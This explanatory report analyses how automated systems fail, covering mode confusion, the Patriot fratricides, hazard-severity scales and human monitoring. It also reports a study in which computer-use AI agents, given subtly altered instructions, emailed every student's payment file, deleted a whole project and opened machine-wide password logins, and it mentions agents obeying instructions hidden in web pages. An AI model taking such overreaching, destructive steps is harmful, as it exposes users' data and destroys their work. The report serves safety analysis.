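*Disuse* means neglecting automation that could help, often because of false alarms. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024) warns that air traffic controllers may disregard alerts if the system that warns of possible collisions often goes off for no reason. Even an accurate alarm can do this when real danger is rare. Suppose an alarm detects 99% of real conflicts and goes off in only 1% of harmless situations, and one situation in 1,000 is a real conflict. In 100,000 situations there would be 99 correct alarms and 999 false ones:

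share of alarms that are correct = 99 / (99 + 999) ≈ 9%

*Abuse* occurs when designers or managers automate a task without due regard for the people who must work with the result, leaving the operator to do whatever the machine can't. For example, a company might automate most of a control room and leave one person to watch all the screens. Parasuraman and Riley note that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse. When designers are responsible, the origin is software design, so only part of this category belongs under system use.

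### Mode confusion

In *mode confusion*, an operator is wrong about which mode a machine is in and may do something that would have been sensible in another. In one of Sheridan and Nadler's cases, the pilots of an Airbus A300 off Florida believed that the automatic throttle was holding their speed. It had disengaged, and the only signs were a green indicator that turned amber and a button light that went out. The aircraft slowed to almost 40 knots below the speed they had set, then stalled.

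Two people can also put a machine into a mode that neither intended. Before an Airbus A320 crashed at Bangalore, the pilot switched off his flight director, an instrument that guides the crew, and assumed the co-pilot would do the same, but the co-pilot's stayed on. When the crew selected a lower altitude, the aircraft therefore entered a descent mode instead of the mode that controls airspeed, which contributed to the crash.

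A related mistake is to misunderstand how a mode works. In 1994 the pilots of an A300 at Nagoya accidentally engaged a mode that makes the aircraft climb away from the runway. One pilot pushed the control column forward, which would have disconnected the autopilot in other aircraft but did not in this one. The pilot and autopilot worked against each other until the aircraft became uncontrollable.

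Sheridan and Nadler reviewed 37 accidents, mostly involving automation, and attributed almost all of them to poor design of the way people and machines work together. They chose the cases for their lessons, so the proportion is weak evidence about accidents in general. One case shows why "operator error" can be a poor description. In 2001 a US soldier in Afghanistan entered a target's coordinates into a handheld device, then changed its battery. The device reset the coordinates to the soldier's own position, and the air strike killed about two dozen people there. The soldier's use of the device triggered the accident, but changing a battery is normal use, so the single label under this scheme would be software design.

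### The Patriot fratricides

Patriot is a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises it, whereas in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units under crew supervision destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three people.

The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) gives several contributing causes. The software's criteria were very broad because they covered such missiles from around the world, not just the known threat from Iraq. The Tornado didn't answer the encrypted signal that asks an aircraft to identify itself, probably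 because of a power failure that its crew could not see. The battery couldn't try an unencrypted signal because it didn't have the codes loaded. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

As a safeguard, commanders then kept the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that somebody could take a second look before it fired. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by the psychologist who led the Army's research on the human side of the incidents, explains how this failed. Radar interference made a false ballistic missile appear on the screens, and an officer at battalion level ordered the launchers to "ready". The officer meant only to prepare them, but either did not know or forgot that the units were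 in automatic mode, in which a ready launcher would fire. A launcher fired, and the missile's seeker found the F-18 instead of a ballistic missile.

An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not stopping the engagement after launch. Hawley considers that judgement hindsight, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. An earlier account, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), applies Parasuraman and Riley's categories. In that account, the causes began with abuse, since nobody had properly worked out which tasks the automation left to operators or whether people could do them. They ended with misuse by crews who trusted the system absolutely. The automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system for fighting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, and Patriot's original guidance was not to use it. After the 1991 Gulf War the Army came to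 rely on the automatic mode, while reducing crews' training and experience.

The two fratricides were 18% of Patriot's 11 engagements by US units, but only about 0.005% of the 41,000 coalition flights that the Defense Science Board (2005) reports. The second figure is misleadingly reassuring because friendly flights outnumbered enemy ballistic missiles by more than 4,000 to one. A mistake on one flight in about 20,000 was therefore enough to produce two wrong engagements alongside nine correct ones. The arithmetic is the same as for the air traffic alarm, but false alarms there led people to ignore the system, whereas Patriot's crews trusted theirs.

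The Board, which advises the Secretary of Defense, recommended giving operators more control. Hawley doubts this is enough, because people are poor at watching for rare mistakes, which was also the operator's job in the 2018 Uber crash. The general who asked for the research described the operators' work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". In Hawley's view, a poorly trained crew makes an automated system fully automated in practice, even with someone at the controls.

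### Tracing misunderstandings before a system is built

Hawley says specialists find such problems more easily once a prototype exists, by which time changes are expensive. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, propose a way to look for them during design. Their example is a hypothetical AI system that recommends changes to an airport's landing schedule. The idea came from a 2023 incident in which a busy controller missed a chance to bring forward the landing of an aircraft that had declared a fuel emergency.

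The method has five steps:

1. Draw a diagram of who does what, with separate lanes for the person and the machine. Each observes, interprets, decides and acts in its own loop.
2. Mark every point where one passes something to the other. Here, the AI recommends a landing sequence and the controller reads it.
3. Ask general questions about how that exchange could fail.
4. Restate the possible failures for the particular system.
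5. Trace each failure back to its causes and forward to its effects.

The question about human intent in Step 3 is whether the person means to use the output as the designer intended. The possible answers are use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Six other questions concern the machine's behaviour. The stability example in the table comes from the paper, and the others are additions.

| Property | Question | Possible failure in the landing example |
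|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How likely is an acceptable output? | The AI puts two aircraft too close together |
| Bias | Do unacceptable outputs follow a pattern? | It repeatedly delays small aircraft |
| Variability | Does the same input give the same output? | It gives two sequences for identical traffic |
| Stability | Does a small change in input change the output greatly? | The recommended sequence keeps changing |
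| Uncertainty | How does the system handle and report confidence? | A guess looks the same as a firm recommendation |
| Robustness | Does performance decline gradually at the edge of the design domain? | An unusual emergency produces a useless sequence |

Larwood and colleagues then trace one failure, a recommendation that the controller can't understand. Poor robustness could cause it if the traffic is near the limit of what the AI can handle, or poor stability could if the sequence changes with every small update. The immediate effect is lost time. If it happens often, the controller may stop reading the recommendations, which is disuse. A controller under pressure might instead accept a recommendation without understanding it, which is misuse.

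So one weakness in the software can lead to opposite mistakes by its users, and an analyst who recorded only the last human action would file them as unrelated problems. As possible remedies, designers could make the AI warn when traffic approaches its limits, and managers could watch for controllers who accept or reject an unusual share of its advice. Larwood and colleagues offer the method as a starting point, and one invented example can't show whether it finds more problems than existing methods. The method doesn't yet include questions about security.

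### Harm from ordinary instructions

AI agents that operate a computer can cause harm even when their users don't intend any. Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, without any attacker or hostile content. They excluded simple slips, such as clicking Delete instead of Save, and looked for cases where an agent misread what the user wanted and deliberately took a harmful step.

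The study started with 66 harmless tasks from OSWorld, a set of tests for agents that operate computers. For each task, a language model proposed a plausible harm and slightly changed the instruction in a way that might cause it, usually by leaving out a limit or giving the agent more discretion. Three other models checked that the new instruction was realistic, could be interpreted safely and did not request the harm. This produced 361 altered instructions. An agent then carried out each one, and a model judged the result. If no harm occurred, another model rewrote the instruction and the agent tried again, up to ten times.

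One altered request was for an agent to email students who had not paid tuition and to "include any supporting finance documents for context". The agent attached a file showing every student's payment status. Another request was for it to clean up untracked files in a project before uploading the work. The project had no saved history, so every file counted as untracked, and the agent deleted them all.

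The table shows how many of the altered instructions eventually led to harm, when GPT-5 did the rewriting.

| Agent | Tasks in the operating system | Tasks across several applications |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 72.5% of 109 | 60.8% of 194 |
| Operator (OpenAI) | 81.6% of 136 | 67.8% of 171 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 85.0% of 60 | 86.7% of 60 |

The automatic judge rated the harm as high or critical for roughly 9% to 15% of the instructions. Most successes needed at least one rewrite aimed at causing harm, so these figures don't measure how often harm occurs in everyday use. People who reviewed a sample of the cases the judge had counted as harmful confirmed 79.5% of them. In a separate test of Claude 4.5 Opus on 30 especially risky operating-system instructions, the judge reported harm for 93.3% of them, but people confirmed it for 56.7%.

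Repeated attempts could also produce harm by chance, whatever the wording. For Haiku and Operator, Jones and colleagues ran each original task five times and kept only those that never caused harm. Haiku passed with 58 of the 66 tasks. If every run had the same chance p of causing harm, that result would suggest:

(1 − p)⁵ = 58/66, so p ≈ 2.5%

Ten attempts at that rate would cause harm about 23% of the time, far below the 60.8% and 72.5% in the table, so the altered wording probably accounts for most of the difference.

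Some instructions also worked on agents they were not written for. Jones and colleagues gave 117 human-checked instructions to seven other versions or makes of agent, three times each. Between 35.0% and 53.8% of the instructions caused harm at least once, depending on the agent. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet the figure was 41.0%, so between 14% and 41% of its individual runs were harmful. Newer models, which are now available, may have different rates.

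In these cases the trigger lies in system use, because the user's wording set off the harm, but the weakness lies in software design. Jones and colleagues found that the agents did not reliably fall back on basic precautions, such as preserving data and limiting changes to what the task needs. An agent with better defaults could have received the same cleanup request and asked before deleting anything. Users can't reasonably be expected to list everything an agent must not do, so if the developer offers the agent for everyday requests in plain language, the single label should be software design.

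### Vulnerabilities created in use

Operators and owners can also create weaknesses in a system that was sound when its developers delivered it. Wrong settings are the most familiar kind. For example, the Patriot battery lacked codes that would have given it a chance to recognise a friendly aircraft, although nobody exploited the omission. Agents can now make such mistakes for their users. In another of Jones and colleagues' examples, a user wanted an account with restricted access, and the agent turned on password logins for the whole computer. This was an accident, but it left a vulnerability that an attacker could use later.

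Excessive permissions increase the damage from other failures. An agent that needs to read one folder may have permission to change every file on the computer, perhaps because its owner found that easier to set up. If the agent misreads a request or follows an instruction hidden in a web page, the extra access lets it destroy or disclose more. Security engineers therefore recommend *least privilege*, which means granting only the access a task requires. This is harder for an agent than for a conventional program, because the agent's owner may not know in advance what access the task will require.

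Credentials are the passwords and digital keys that prove who is giving a command. A user might paste one into an agent's instructions, or leave one in a project folder that the agent later publishes. Anyone who finds it can give commands that the system would normally accept, without exploiting a flaw in the code. Replacing the credential stops further use of the exposed one but doesn't undo what the intruder has already done.

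An attacker can also deceive the operator. A drone operator might switch off a limit on where the aircraft can fly because of a forged message from the manufacturer, or the user of an AI agent might approve a payment because the request describes it misleadingly. The attacker then relies on the approval step that is supposed to protect the system. This step works better if the operator can check requests against a separate source, and if requests are rare enough that people still read them. Attackers can also exploit disuse by setting off false alarms until staff ignore or disable the alarms.

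### Who is responsible for foreseeable misuse?

Manufacturers often blame users who ignore instructions, while safety engineers tend to count misuse as a design fault if the designers could have foreseen it. Under ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise when cars misread their surroundings, developers should also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse.

The dispute arose over two fatal crashes of Ford Mustang Mach-E cars in San Antonio and Philadelphia. Both drivers were using BlueCruise, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel but requires them to watch the road. The National Transportation Safety Board's report, NTSB (2026), lists drunk driving among the safety issues, along with limitations of driver monitoring and deficiencies in how Ford implemented the system. NTSB found that the Philadelphia driver failed to respond to stationary vehicles because of alcohol and distraction.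 It found that the distraction was probably from a phone and stemmed from "overreliance on and misuse of" the automation.

CarPro's *NTSB Cites Driver Inattention in BlueCruise Fatal Crashes* quotes Ford's response that the investigation "found no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". A manufacturer in this position has a reasonable case. Drivers know that they must not drink or look at a phone, no design can prevent every reckless act, and almost any misuse looks foreseeable after a crash. Stricter monitoring could also lead to disuse, because a camera that often mistakes a glance at the mirror for inattention could annoy careful drivers into switching the feature off.

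It can be called a design fault because a manufacturer deals with thousands of drivers and can be confident that some will stop paying attention, even if it can't tell which. Hawley says that, with automation in general, specialists can predict the kinds of mistake people will make much better than when or how often they will make them. Designers mainly need to know the kind. They can also change every car, whereas a warning has to work on each driver separately. NTSB accordingly asked for federal guidelines that would promote attention by design, reduce complacency and misuse, and set maximum speeds for such systems. It also asked for changes to BlueCruise to reduce speeding and improve drivers' attention.

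Ford's statement and the investigators' findings are compatible, because equipment can work as specified even when the specification makes too little allowance for how people behave. For Philadelphia, an analyst should record system use as the origin of the trigger and software design as one origin of the weakness. The single label would be system use, because the driver broke the conditions of use, and statistics based on that label alone would favour manufacturers.

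The word "foreseeable" still needs a limit, or designers would be responsible for every misuse. One workable test is whether people had already misused this product, or a similar one, in the same way. Looking at a phone while the car steers itself clearly meets that test. Defeating the monitoring camera by a method nobody had reported before would not, at least the first time.

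## How should consequences be classified and graded?

The origin of a failure doesn't determine its consequence, so an analyst has to record the two separately. For example, if a self-driving car brakes hard because its perception software detects an obstacle that isn't there, the consequence depends on the car's surroundings.

| Setting | What the car does | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet street with nobody behind | Stops for no reason | Passengers lose a few seconds |
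| Freeway with a truck close behind | Stops suddenly, and the truck hits it | Injuries or deaths |
| Red light, where the car is already waiting | Stays where it is | None |

The error becomes a failure on the quiet street but not at the red light. An analyst who looked only at the outcome on the quiet street might dismiss the failure, although the same fault could kill somebody on a freeway the next day. It is therefore worth recording both the actual outcome and the worst plausible one. Standard grading methods mostly grade the latter, because engineers use them to decide what to fix before anybody gets hurt.

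### Four viewpoints on a failure

Avižienis and colleagues describe failures from four viewpoints, one of which is whether the content or the timing is wrong. The false obstacle is a *content failure* of the perception module, and reporting a real obstacle two seconds late would be a *timing failure*. When both are wrong, the system either halts or behaves erratically.

Failures can also be classified by whether the system warns its users. A drone that reports losing its position has had a *signalled* failure, and one that reports a false position has had an *unsignalled* failure. The warning mechanism can also fail, either by staying silent or by raising a false alarm.

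Consistency matters when a system has several users. If an online service reported the same imaginary obstacle to two cars, the failure would be consistent, but if it reported the obstacle to only one of them, the failure would be inconsistent, or *Byzantine*, and the cars might make conflicting plans.

The remaining viewpoint is consequences, which engineers grade by severity. The criteria depend on what people need from the system. They might be the length of an outage, the danger to life, the type of information disclosed or the extent of the damage to data. Engineers generally set a maximum acceptable probability for each severity level.

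Avižienis and colleagues define only the two ends of the scale. In a *minor* failure, the harm is about as large as the benefit that correct service provides. In a *catastrophic* failure, the harm is orders of magnitude larger than the benefit, or too large to compare with it. If a robotaxi ride is worth $20, making the passenger wait for another car is a minor failure and killing the passenger is catastrophic. But a $2,000 dent costs a hundred times as much as the ride, so on a literal reading it would be catastrophic too. An analyst could compare the dent with the benefit of a year's rides, but then the grade would depend on the period chosen.

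Stopping is not always a minor failure. Avižienis and colleagues call a system *fail-halt* if its failures are, to an acceptable extent, only halts, and *fail-safe* if they are all minor. A robotaxi that stops in every uncertain situation may be fail-halt, but it may not be fail-safe if it stops in front of a fire truck, as some did in San Francisco.

### Severity and probability in MIL-STD-882E

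The US military grades hazards by severity and probability under the Department of Defense standard *System Safety* (2012), usually called MIL-STD-882E. The standard has four severity categories, and a hazard belongs in a category if it could cause any one of the harms listed there.

| Category | Harm to people | Money lost | Environmental damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | $10 million or more | Significant and irreversible |
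| Critical | Permanent partial disability, or at least three people in hospital | $1 million to under $10 million | Significant but reversible |
| Marginal | Injury or illness that costs at least one working day | $100,000 to under $1 million | Moderate but reversible |
| Negligible | Injury or illness that costs no working days | Under $100,000 | Minimal |

The probability levels are frequent, probable, occasional, remote, improbable and eliminated. A matrix assigns each combination of severity and probability a High, Serious, Medium or Low risk. For a catastrophic hazard, the risk is High if the probability is at least occasional, Serious if it is remote and Medium if it is improbable. Training and warnings can never reduce a hazard's probability to "eliminated".

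To compare this method with others, suppose the false obstacle comes from an online service that shares obstacle reports among cars without checking who sent them. A false report could come from another car's broken sensor or from an attacker. A crash on a freeway could kill somebody, so its severity is catastrophic. If such a crash is unlikely but possible during one car's life, its probability is remote and the risk is Serious.

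The standard describes each probability level separately for one item and for a whole fleet. Suppose the chance of this crash is 1 in 10,000 over a car's life. In a fleet of 3,871 cars, the number in one of Waymo's recalls, the chance of at least one crash is:

1 − (1 − 0.0001)³⁸⁷¹ ≈ 32%

This calculation assumes that the crashes are independent, which would be badly wrong if an attacker sent a false report to every car at once. The probability of an attack is also hard to estimate, because it can rise suddenly if somebody publishes a method. The standard defines a mishap as unintentional harm, so an analyst has to decide whether a crash that an attacker intended counts as one. It seems sensible to include it, since the car's owner and designers did not intend it.

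### Severity, exposure and controllability in ISO 26262

ISO 26262, the standard for malfunctions in road vehicles, rates severity, exposure and controllability. As Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* explains, severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries), and exposure from E0 (incredible) to E4 (high probability). Exposure means how often a car is in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous, not how often the malfunction occurs. Controllability runs from C0 (drivers can generally avoid the harm) to C3 (avoiding it is difficult or impossible).

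Engineers can find the result by adding the three numbers, according to *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018). The result is an *automotive safety integrity level* (ASIL), which determines how strict the safety requirements are:

| S + E + C | Level |
|---|---|
| 10 | ASIL D (strictest) |
| 9 | ASIL C |
| 8 | ASIL B |
| 7 | ASIL A |
| 6 or less, or a zero in any rating | No ASIL |

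The false obstacle on the freeway is rated S3 for severity. Its exposure is E4 if cars often have traffic close behind them, and its controllability might be C2 if an attentive driver could override the brakes in time. The sum is 9, which gives ASIL C. The controllability classes assume an attentive driver, as *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes. In a driverless car, the controllability would generally be C3, which raises the level to ASIL D.

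An ASIL combines a hazard's severity (S) with exposure (E) and controllability (C), so hazards with very different consequences can get the same level. A fatal hazard in a rare situation (S3 + E2 + C3) and a hazard of light injuries in a common one (S1 + E4 + C3) both add up to 8, which is ASIL B. Comparisons of consequence should therefore use the severity rating alone. *Risk Management Core* (2023) makes a related criticism, that the standard uses one level for both how much safeguards must reduce a risk and how dependable they must be.

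Exposure ratings also assume that dangerous situations arise by chance. An attacker can wait until the car is in one, so a low exposure rating is weak evidence that an attack is unlikely to cause harm.

### CVSS scores for vulnerabilities

Security engineers usually grade vulnerabilities from 0 to 10 with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). FIRST, a US nonprofit that supports computer security incident response teams, sets out version 4.0 in *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023). The *base score* combines how easily an attacker can exploit the vulnerability with the effects on confidentiality, integrity and availability in the vulnerable system and in others. Organisations can then adjust the score for current threats and their own circumstances.

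The National Vulnerability Database's *Vulnerability Metrics*, a US government page, labels Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) scores from 7.0 to 8.9 High and those from 9.0 upwards Critical. It also states that "CVSS is not a measure of risk".

In the example, anyone on the internet can send a false obstacle report without an account, special preparation or help from a user. The effect on integrity is high because the car acts on the false data, but the attack doesn't disclose any data or shut anything down. These ratings give a base score of 8.7, which is High.

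The next table adds a shuttle that runs the same software but drives slowly around a car park, where the worst plausible outcome is a minor collision that injures nobody.

| Method | What it combines | Freeway car | Car-park shuttle |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIL-STD-882E | Severity and probability of harm | Catastrophic and remote: Serious | Negligible and remote: Low |
| ISO 26262 | Severity, exposure and the driver's control | S3 + E4 + C2: ASIL C | S0: no ASIL |
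| CVSS base score | Ease of attack and effects on computer systems | 8.7: High | 8.7: High |

The two safety standards give the shuttle a much lower grade. The CVSS base score stays the same because it describes the software and assumes a reasonable worst case across all its deployments. If the attacker had to plug a device into the car, the CVSS score would fall, although the crash would be just as bad.

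The methods also grade deaths differently. One death is catastrophic in MIL-STD-882E. The definitions of injury in CVSS are from IEC 61508, a general safety standard, in which one death is critical and only multiple deaths are catastrophic. In ISO 26262, one death and multiple deaths are both S3. None of these scales separates a crash that kills two people from one that kills hundreds, so an analyst should record the number of deaths as well as the grade.

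### How well does CVSS capture physical harm?

FIRST lists "life or property threatened" as a factor outside the scope of CVSS. Version 4.0 nevertheless added ratings for safety. According to SecurityWeek, FIRST said these made the system more applicable to industrial and connected devices.

Safety can be recorded in two places, both optional. An organisation that uses the product can set the effect on other systems to "Safety" if an attack could predictably cause a major injury or worse. In the freeway example, this would move the score into the Critical band. The supplier can also record a safety rating as supplemental information, but this never changes the score.

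The National Vulnerability Database supplies only base metrics, so its scores leave out both. An organisation that repaired vulnerabilities in order of these scores would give the false obstacle the same priority as a flaw that let an outsider read every customer's trip history, which could also score 8.7. Even a score of 10.0 may mean only that a supplier withheld the details, because the database scores missing details as the worst case.

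This arrangement is reasonable for the supplier of a software library, who may not know whether it will end up in a vending machine or a surgical robot and so leaves safety to the organisation that does. It is harder to defend for a car manufacturer, which knows that its product travels at speed among people.

Filling in the safety rating helps only a little, because its only substantive values are "negligible" and "present" (*Safety*, CERT Coordination Center, Carnegie Mellon University). A broken leg and a crash that kills dozens of people would presumably both be rated "present".

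CERT/CC also publishes a finer scale, *Safety Impact*, which keeps the four grades of IEC 61508 but adds harm to operators, machinery, the environment, finances and mental health. The worst type of harm sets the grade. The criterion for operators is particularly useful for autonomous systems. If keeping the system safe takes an operator's full attention, the grade is marginal even if nobody is injured. If doing so is beyond the operator's abilities and conditions worsen as a result, the grade is critical.

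CVSS also has no obvious category for some attacks on perception. It classifies attacks by whether the attacker acts over a network, from a nearby network, through access to the machine's software or by touching the machine. Someone who puts up a billboard that makes passing cars steer wrongly does none of these.

### Reversibility, reach and time to detection

When an AI agent fails, it helps to record whether people can undo the harm, how far it extends and how long it takes somebody to notice. Unlike a road crash, which is over in seconds and usually leaves visible damage, an agent's failure may go unnoticed for weeks and affect people who have never heard of the agent.

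**Reversibility.** MIL-STD-882E applies reversibility only to environmental damage, although its categories for permanent disability imply a similar distinction for people. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) applies it more widely, sorting uses of agents into four tiers. The critical tier covers irreversible harm, and the high tier covers significant but recoverable harm. The lower tiers cover limited consequences and work that people can easily check.

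Their examples are mostly whole fields, such as healthcare (critical) and code deployment (high). But a hospital's agent might only move an appointment, which staff can move back, while a coding agent might delete the only copy of a project. Grading each action an agent can take would be more accurate but would take more work.

**Reach.** *Toward Intelligent Autonomous Agents for Cyber Defense* (Kott, Thomas and colleagues, 2018), the report of a NATO research workshop, treats impact and reach as separate factors in risk. For a weapon, impact is the damage it can do and reach is its range. The report recommends that reach not exceed what the mission needs.

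This rule is harder to apply to a networked agent, because its reach may include every device on the network. Disconnecting a system does not guarantee containment. Kott and colleagues cite Stuxnet, a computer worm that was designed for a specific target but spread beyond it and had unintended effects.

Reach also grows when many machines follow the same rule. In another of their examples, a network gateway learns to slow down when traffic from one source surges. This may be sensible for one gateway, but if all of them do it in an emergency, the network slows when people need it most.

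**Time to detection.** Some harm accumulates until a person or a monitor stops it:

harm ≈ rate of harm × (time to notice + time to stop)

Syed and colleagues give the example of an agent stuck in a loop that makes 10,000 unintended calls to an outside service. At one call a second, this would take about 2.8 hours. A monitor that checked every ten minutes and stopped the agent immediately would limit it to about 600 calls.

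Fast detection is less useful after a single irreversible act, such as sending a confidential file to a stranger. But the speed of detection can determine whether an act is reversible. If an agent deletes a file and the owner keeps backups for 30 days, the owner can recover the file on day 29 but not on day 40.

The table shows these properties for the freeway crash and for two failures from the experiments by Jones and colleagues, in which agents received ordinary instructions. The entries are judgements based on short descriptions.

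| Case | Can people undo it? | Reach | Time to detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A car brakes for a false obstacle and a truck hits it | Not if somebody dies | People in both vehicles and in nearby traffic | Immediate |
| An agent emails out a file showing every student's payment status | No, because recipients can keep copies | Every student in the file | Until somebody opens the attachment |
| An agent deletes all the files in a project with no saved history | Only with a separate backup | One project and the people who rely on it | Until the owner next looks for the files |

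Both of the agents' failures would be negligible on a scale of physical injury. Under MIL-STD-882E, they would probably also be negligible in cost unless the losses reached $100,000. A school or a programmer would be unlikely to accept that grade, so a scale for agents needs categories for privacy and lost work.

### How a recent taxonomy rates agents' failures

Syed and colleagues also rate 12 types of agent failure, five as critical and seven as high. They use four criteria: how widely the harm could spread, whether people can reverse it, how autonomous the agent was at the time, and how easily somebody could detect the failure before it did harm. They describe the ratings as "author-assigned illustrative assessments", not as validated risk scores.

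Where the consequences depend heavily on the setting, each rating assumes a typical high-stakes scenario. This may be why none is below high, so the ratings do little to separate serious failures from trivial ones. Some ratings are also debatable. An agent that sends spam to get more replies is rated critical, while one that deletes active files because their names match "old" is rated only high. Many people would reverse those ratings if the files had no backups.

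The criterion for autonomy causes a different problem. If more autonomy raises the severity rating, the ratings will tend to show that more autonomous agents fail more severely, even when their failures do no more harm. ASILs have the same problem, because the controllability rating gets worse when nobody is driving. A fair test of whether autonomy makes consequences worse needs a severity grade that includes neither autonomy nor controllability.

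In Jones and colleagues' experiments, a language model graded the harm from what an agent did rather than from a typical scenario, but it sometimes flagged harm that people did not confirm.

It is safer to write down the outcome in plain terms, such as how many people died or whose records leaked, before grading it on a named scale. Other analysts can then regrade the case on a different scale without investigating it again.

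## Does more autonomy make unintended behaviour more likely?

More autonomy can make harm more or less likely, because it tends to change several things at once. The system may make fewer mistakes, people may catch fewer of them, and the system may act many more times between checks. The answer also depends on whether an analyst counts failures per action, per task or per year.

### Mistakes made and mistakes missed

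Suppose an AI agent pays a company's invoices and a clerk checks each payment before it goes out. A wrong payment is a failure of the agent, but for the company's payment system as a whole it is a fault, which causes harm only if the clerk misses it:

harmful events per action = fault rate × share of faults that people miss

If the agent gets 1 payment in 100 wrong and the clerk catches 90% of the faults, the result is:

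0.01 × 0.10 = 0.001, or 1 harmful payment in 1,000

The company then buys a better agent, which gets only 1 payment in 500 wrong. The clerk comes to trust it, checks less carefully and catches only 30% of the faults:

0.002 × 0.70 = 0.0014, or 1.4 harmful payments in 1,000

The better agent makes a fifth as many mistakes as the old one but does 40% more harm, because the clerk now misses seven times the share of mistakes. To do no more harm than the old agent, it would need a mistake rate one seventh of the old agent's, or about 1 in 700. With no clerk, the rate would have to fall to 1 in 1,000.

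These numbers are invented, but the two terms probably affect each other in practice. A clerk who finds one mistake in every hundred payments has a reason to keep checking, but may stop if mistakes become very rare.

The formula leaves out the harm people cause by changing good decisions. Suppose the careful clerk wrongly changes 1 good payment in 2,000. The old agent's total then rises to about 1.5 in 1,000, slightly worse than the better agent's total with a clerk who leaves good payments alone. Taking a person out of a decision can therefore reduce harm if that person introduces more errors than they correct.

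### Longer tasks

A more autonomous agent usually takes more steps before anybody looks at the result. If every step has the same chance p of a fault, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one fault in n steps is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table uses p = 0.001, or one fault in 1,000 steps on average.

| Steps in the task | Chance of at least one fault |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 10% |
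| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99% |

To keep the chance of a fault at 1% over 1,000 steps, the fault rate per step would have to fall to about 1 in 100,000. An agent could become ten times more reliable at each step and still fail more often per task if people gave it tasks a hundred times longer.

In practice, faults at different steps are rarely independent. Suppose an agent completes nine tasks in ten without a fault, but misunderstands something in the tenth and gets 1 step in 100 wrong. The average is still one fault in 1,000 steps, but only about 10% of 1,000-step tasks contain a fault, and those contain about ten each. An agent may also notice a fault and repair it before it matters. The formula is therefore a reasonable guide to how quickly risk can grow with task length, but it doesn't reliably predict how often a particular agent will fail.

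### Do people monitor less well as automation rises?

Psychologists use the term *lumberjack effect* for the idea that more automation helps people while it works but leaves them worse off when it fails, just as taller trees fall harder. For example, a surgeon with a highly automated navigation aid should work faster than one with a simpler aid but cope less well if the aid goes wrong.

In 2014 Linda Onnasch and colleagues tested this by combining 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. Within each experiment, they ranked the conditions by how much the automation did and again by people's results, then calculated how well the two rankings agreed. A score of +1 means the rankings match exactly, −1 means they are opposite, and 0 means they are unrelated.

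| What the experiments measured | Experiments | Average agreement with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down and people took over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |
| Awareness of what the system was doing | 11 | −0.29 |

The averages fit the lumberjack effect, though the individual experiments varied. Awareness fell with automation in five experiments, rose in two and showed no relation in four.

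The trade-off looked sharpest in six experiments where the automation went from analysing information to choosing actions, with a score of −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. But the paper's table gives a figure for that measure for only two of the six, so the score is based on very little data.

The experiments also provide only indirect evidence about the share of faults that people miss, because taking over a task after a breakdown is a different skill from noticing a wrong payment in a long list of correct ones. Most participants were also students, and experienced operators might do better.

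In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019), Jamieson and Skraaning had experienced, licensed crews carry out realistic procedures in a nuclear power plant simulator with varying levels of computer automation. The crews' awareness improved as automation increased, and they did not handle failures any worse.

The next year, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, raised five objections:

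- The failure was in the plant, where a valve would not close, while the computer that helped the crews kept working.
- The test of awareness asked which readings mattered, not what the readings were.
- The operators' own ratings did suggest that automation left them less involved.
- With eight crews in each condition, the study might have been too small to detect a difference.
- It did not measure routine performance, so it could not compare routine work with failures.

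Jamieson and Skraaning kept their sceptical conclusion in *The Harder They Fall* (2020).

The objection about the valve seems the most serious. A computer that helps people deal with a broken valve should improve their response to broken valves, but that reveals little about what happens when the computer itself is wrong. Wickens and colleagues also accept that the evidence on whether the effect extends to complex work "remains ambiguous". An engineer can't use either side's work to estimate how many faults a trained operator will miss.

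The evidence from driving is also mixed. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) notes that some earlier studies found a marked increase in glances away from the road when the automation was on, while others did not. Wang and colleagues describe an extreme case, a driver who had used Tesla's Autopilot regularly for months and had posted videos praising it. On the driver's last trip, their hands were on the wheel for 25 seconds of the 37 minutes that the system was on, despite seven visual and six audible warnings. This case shows that supervision can lapse almost completely, but not how often that happens.

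### Driverless cars and human drivers

At Level 4, nobody in the car has to watch the road. Remote workers may respond when a car sends a request for help, but in most dangerous moments people miss close to 100% of faults, so safety depends almost entirely on the machine's fault rate. Crash records are therefore a good test of whether a machine can be reliable enough to make up for the lost supervision.

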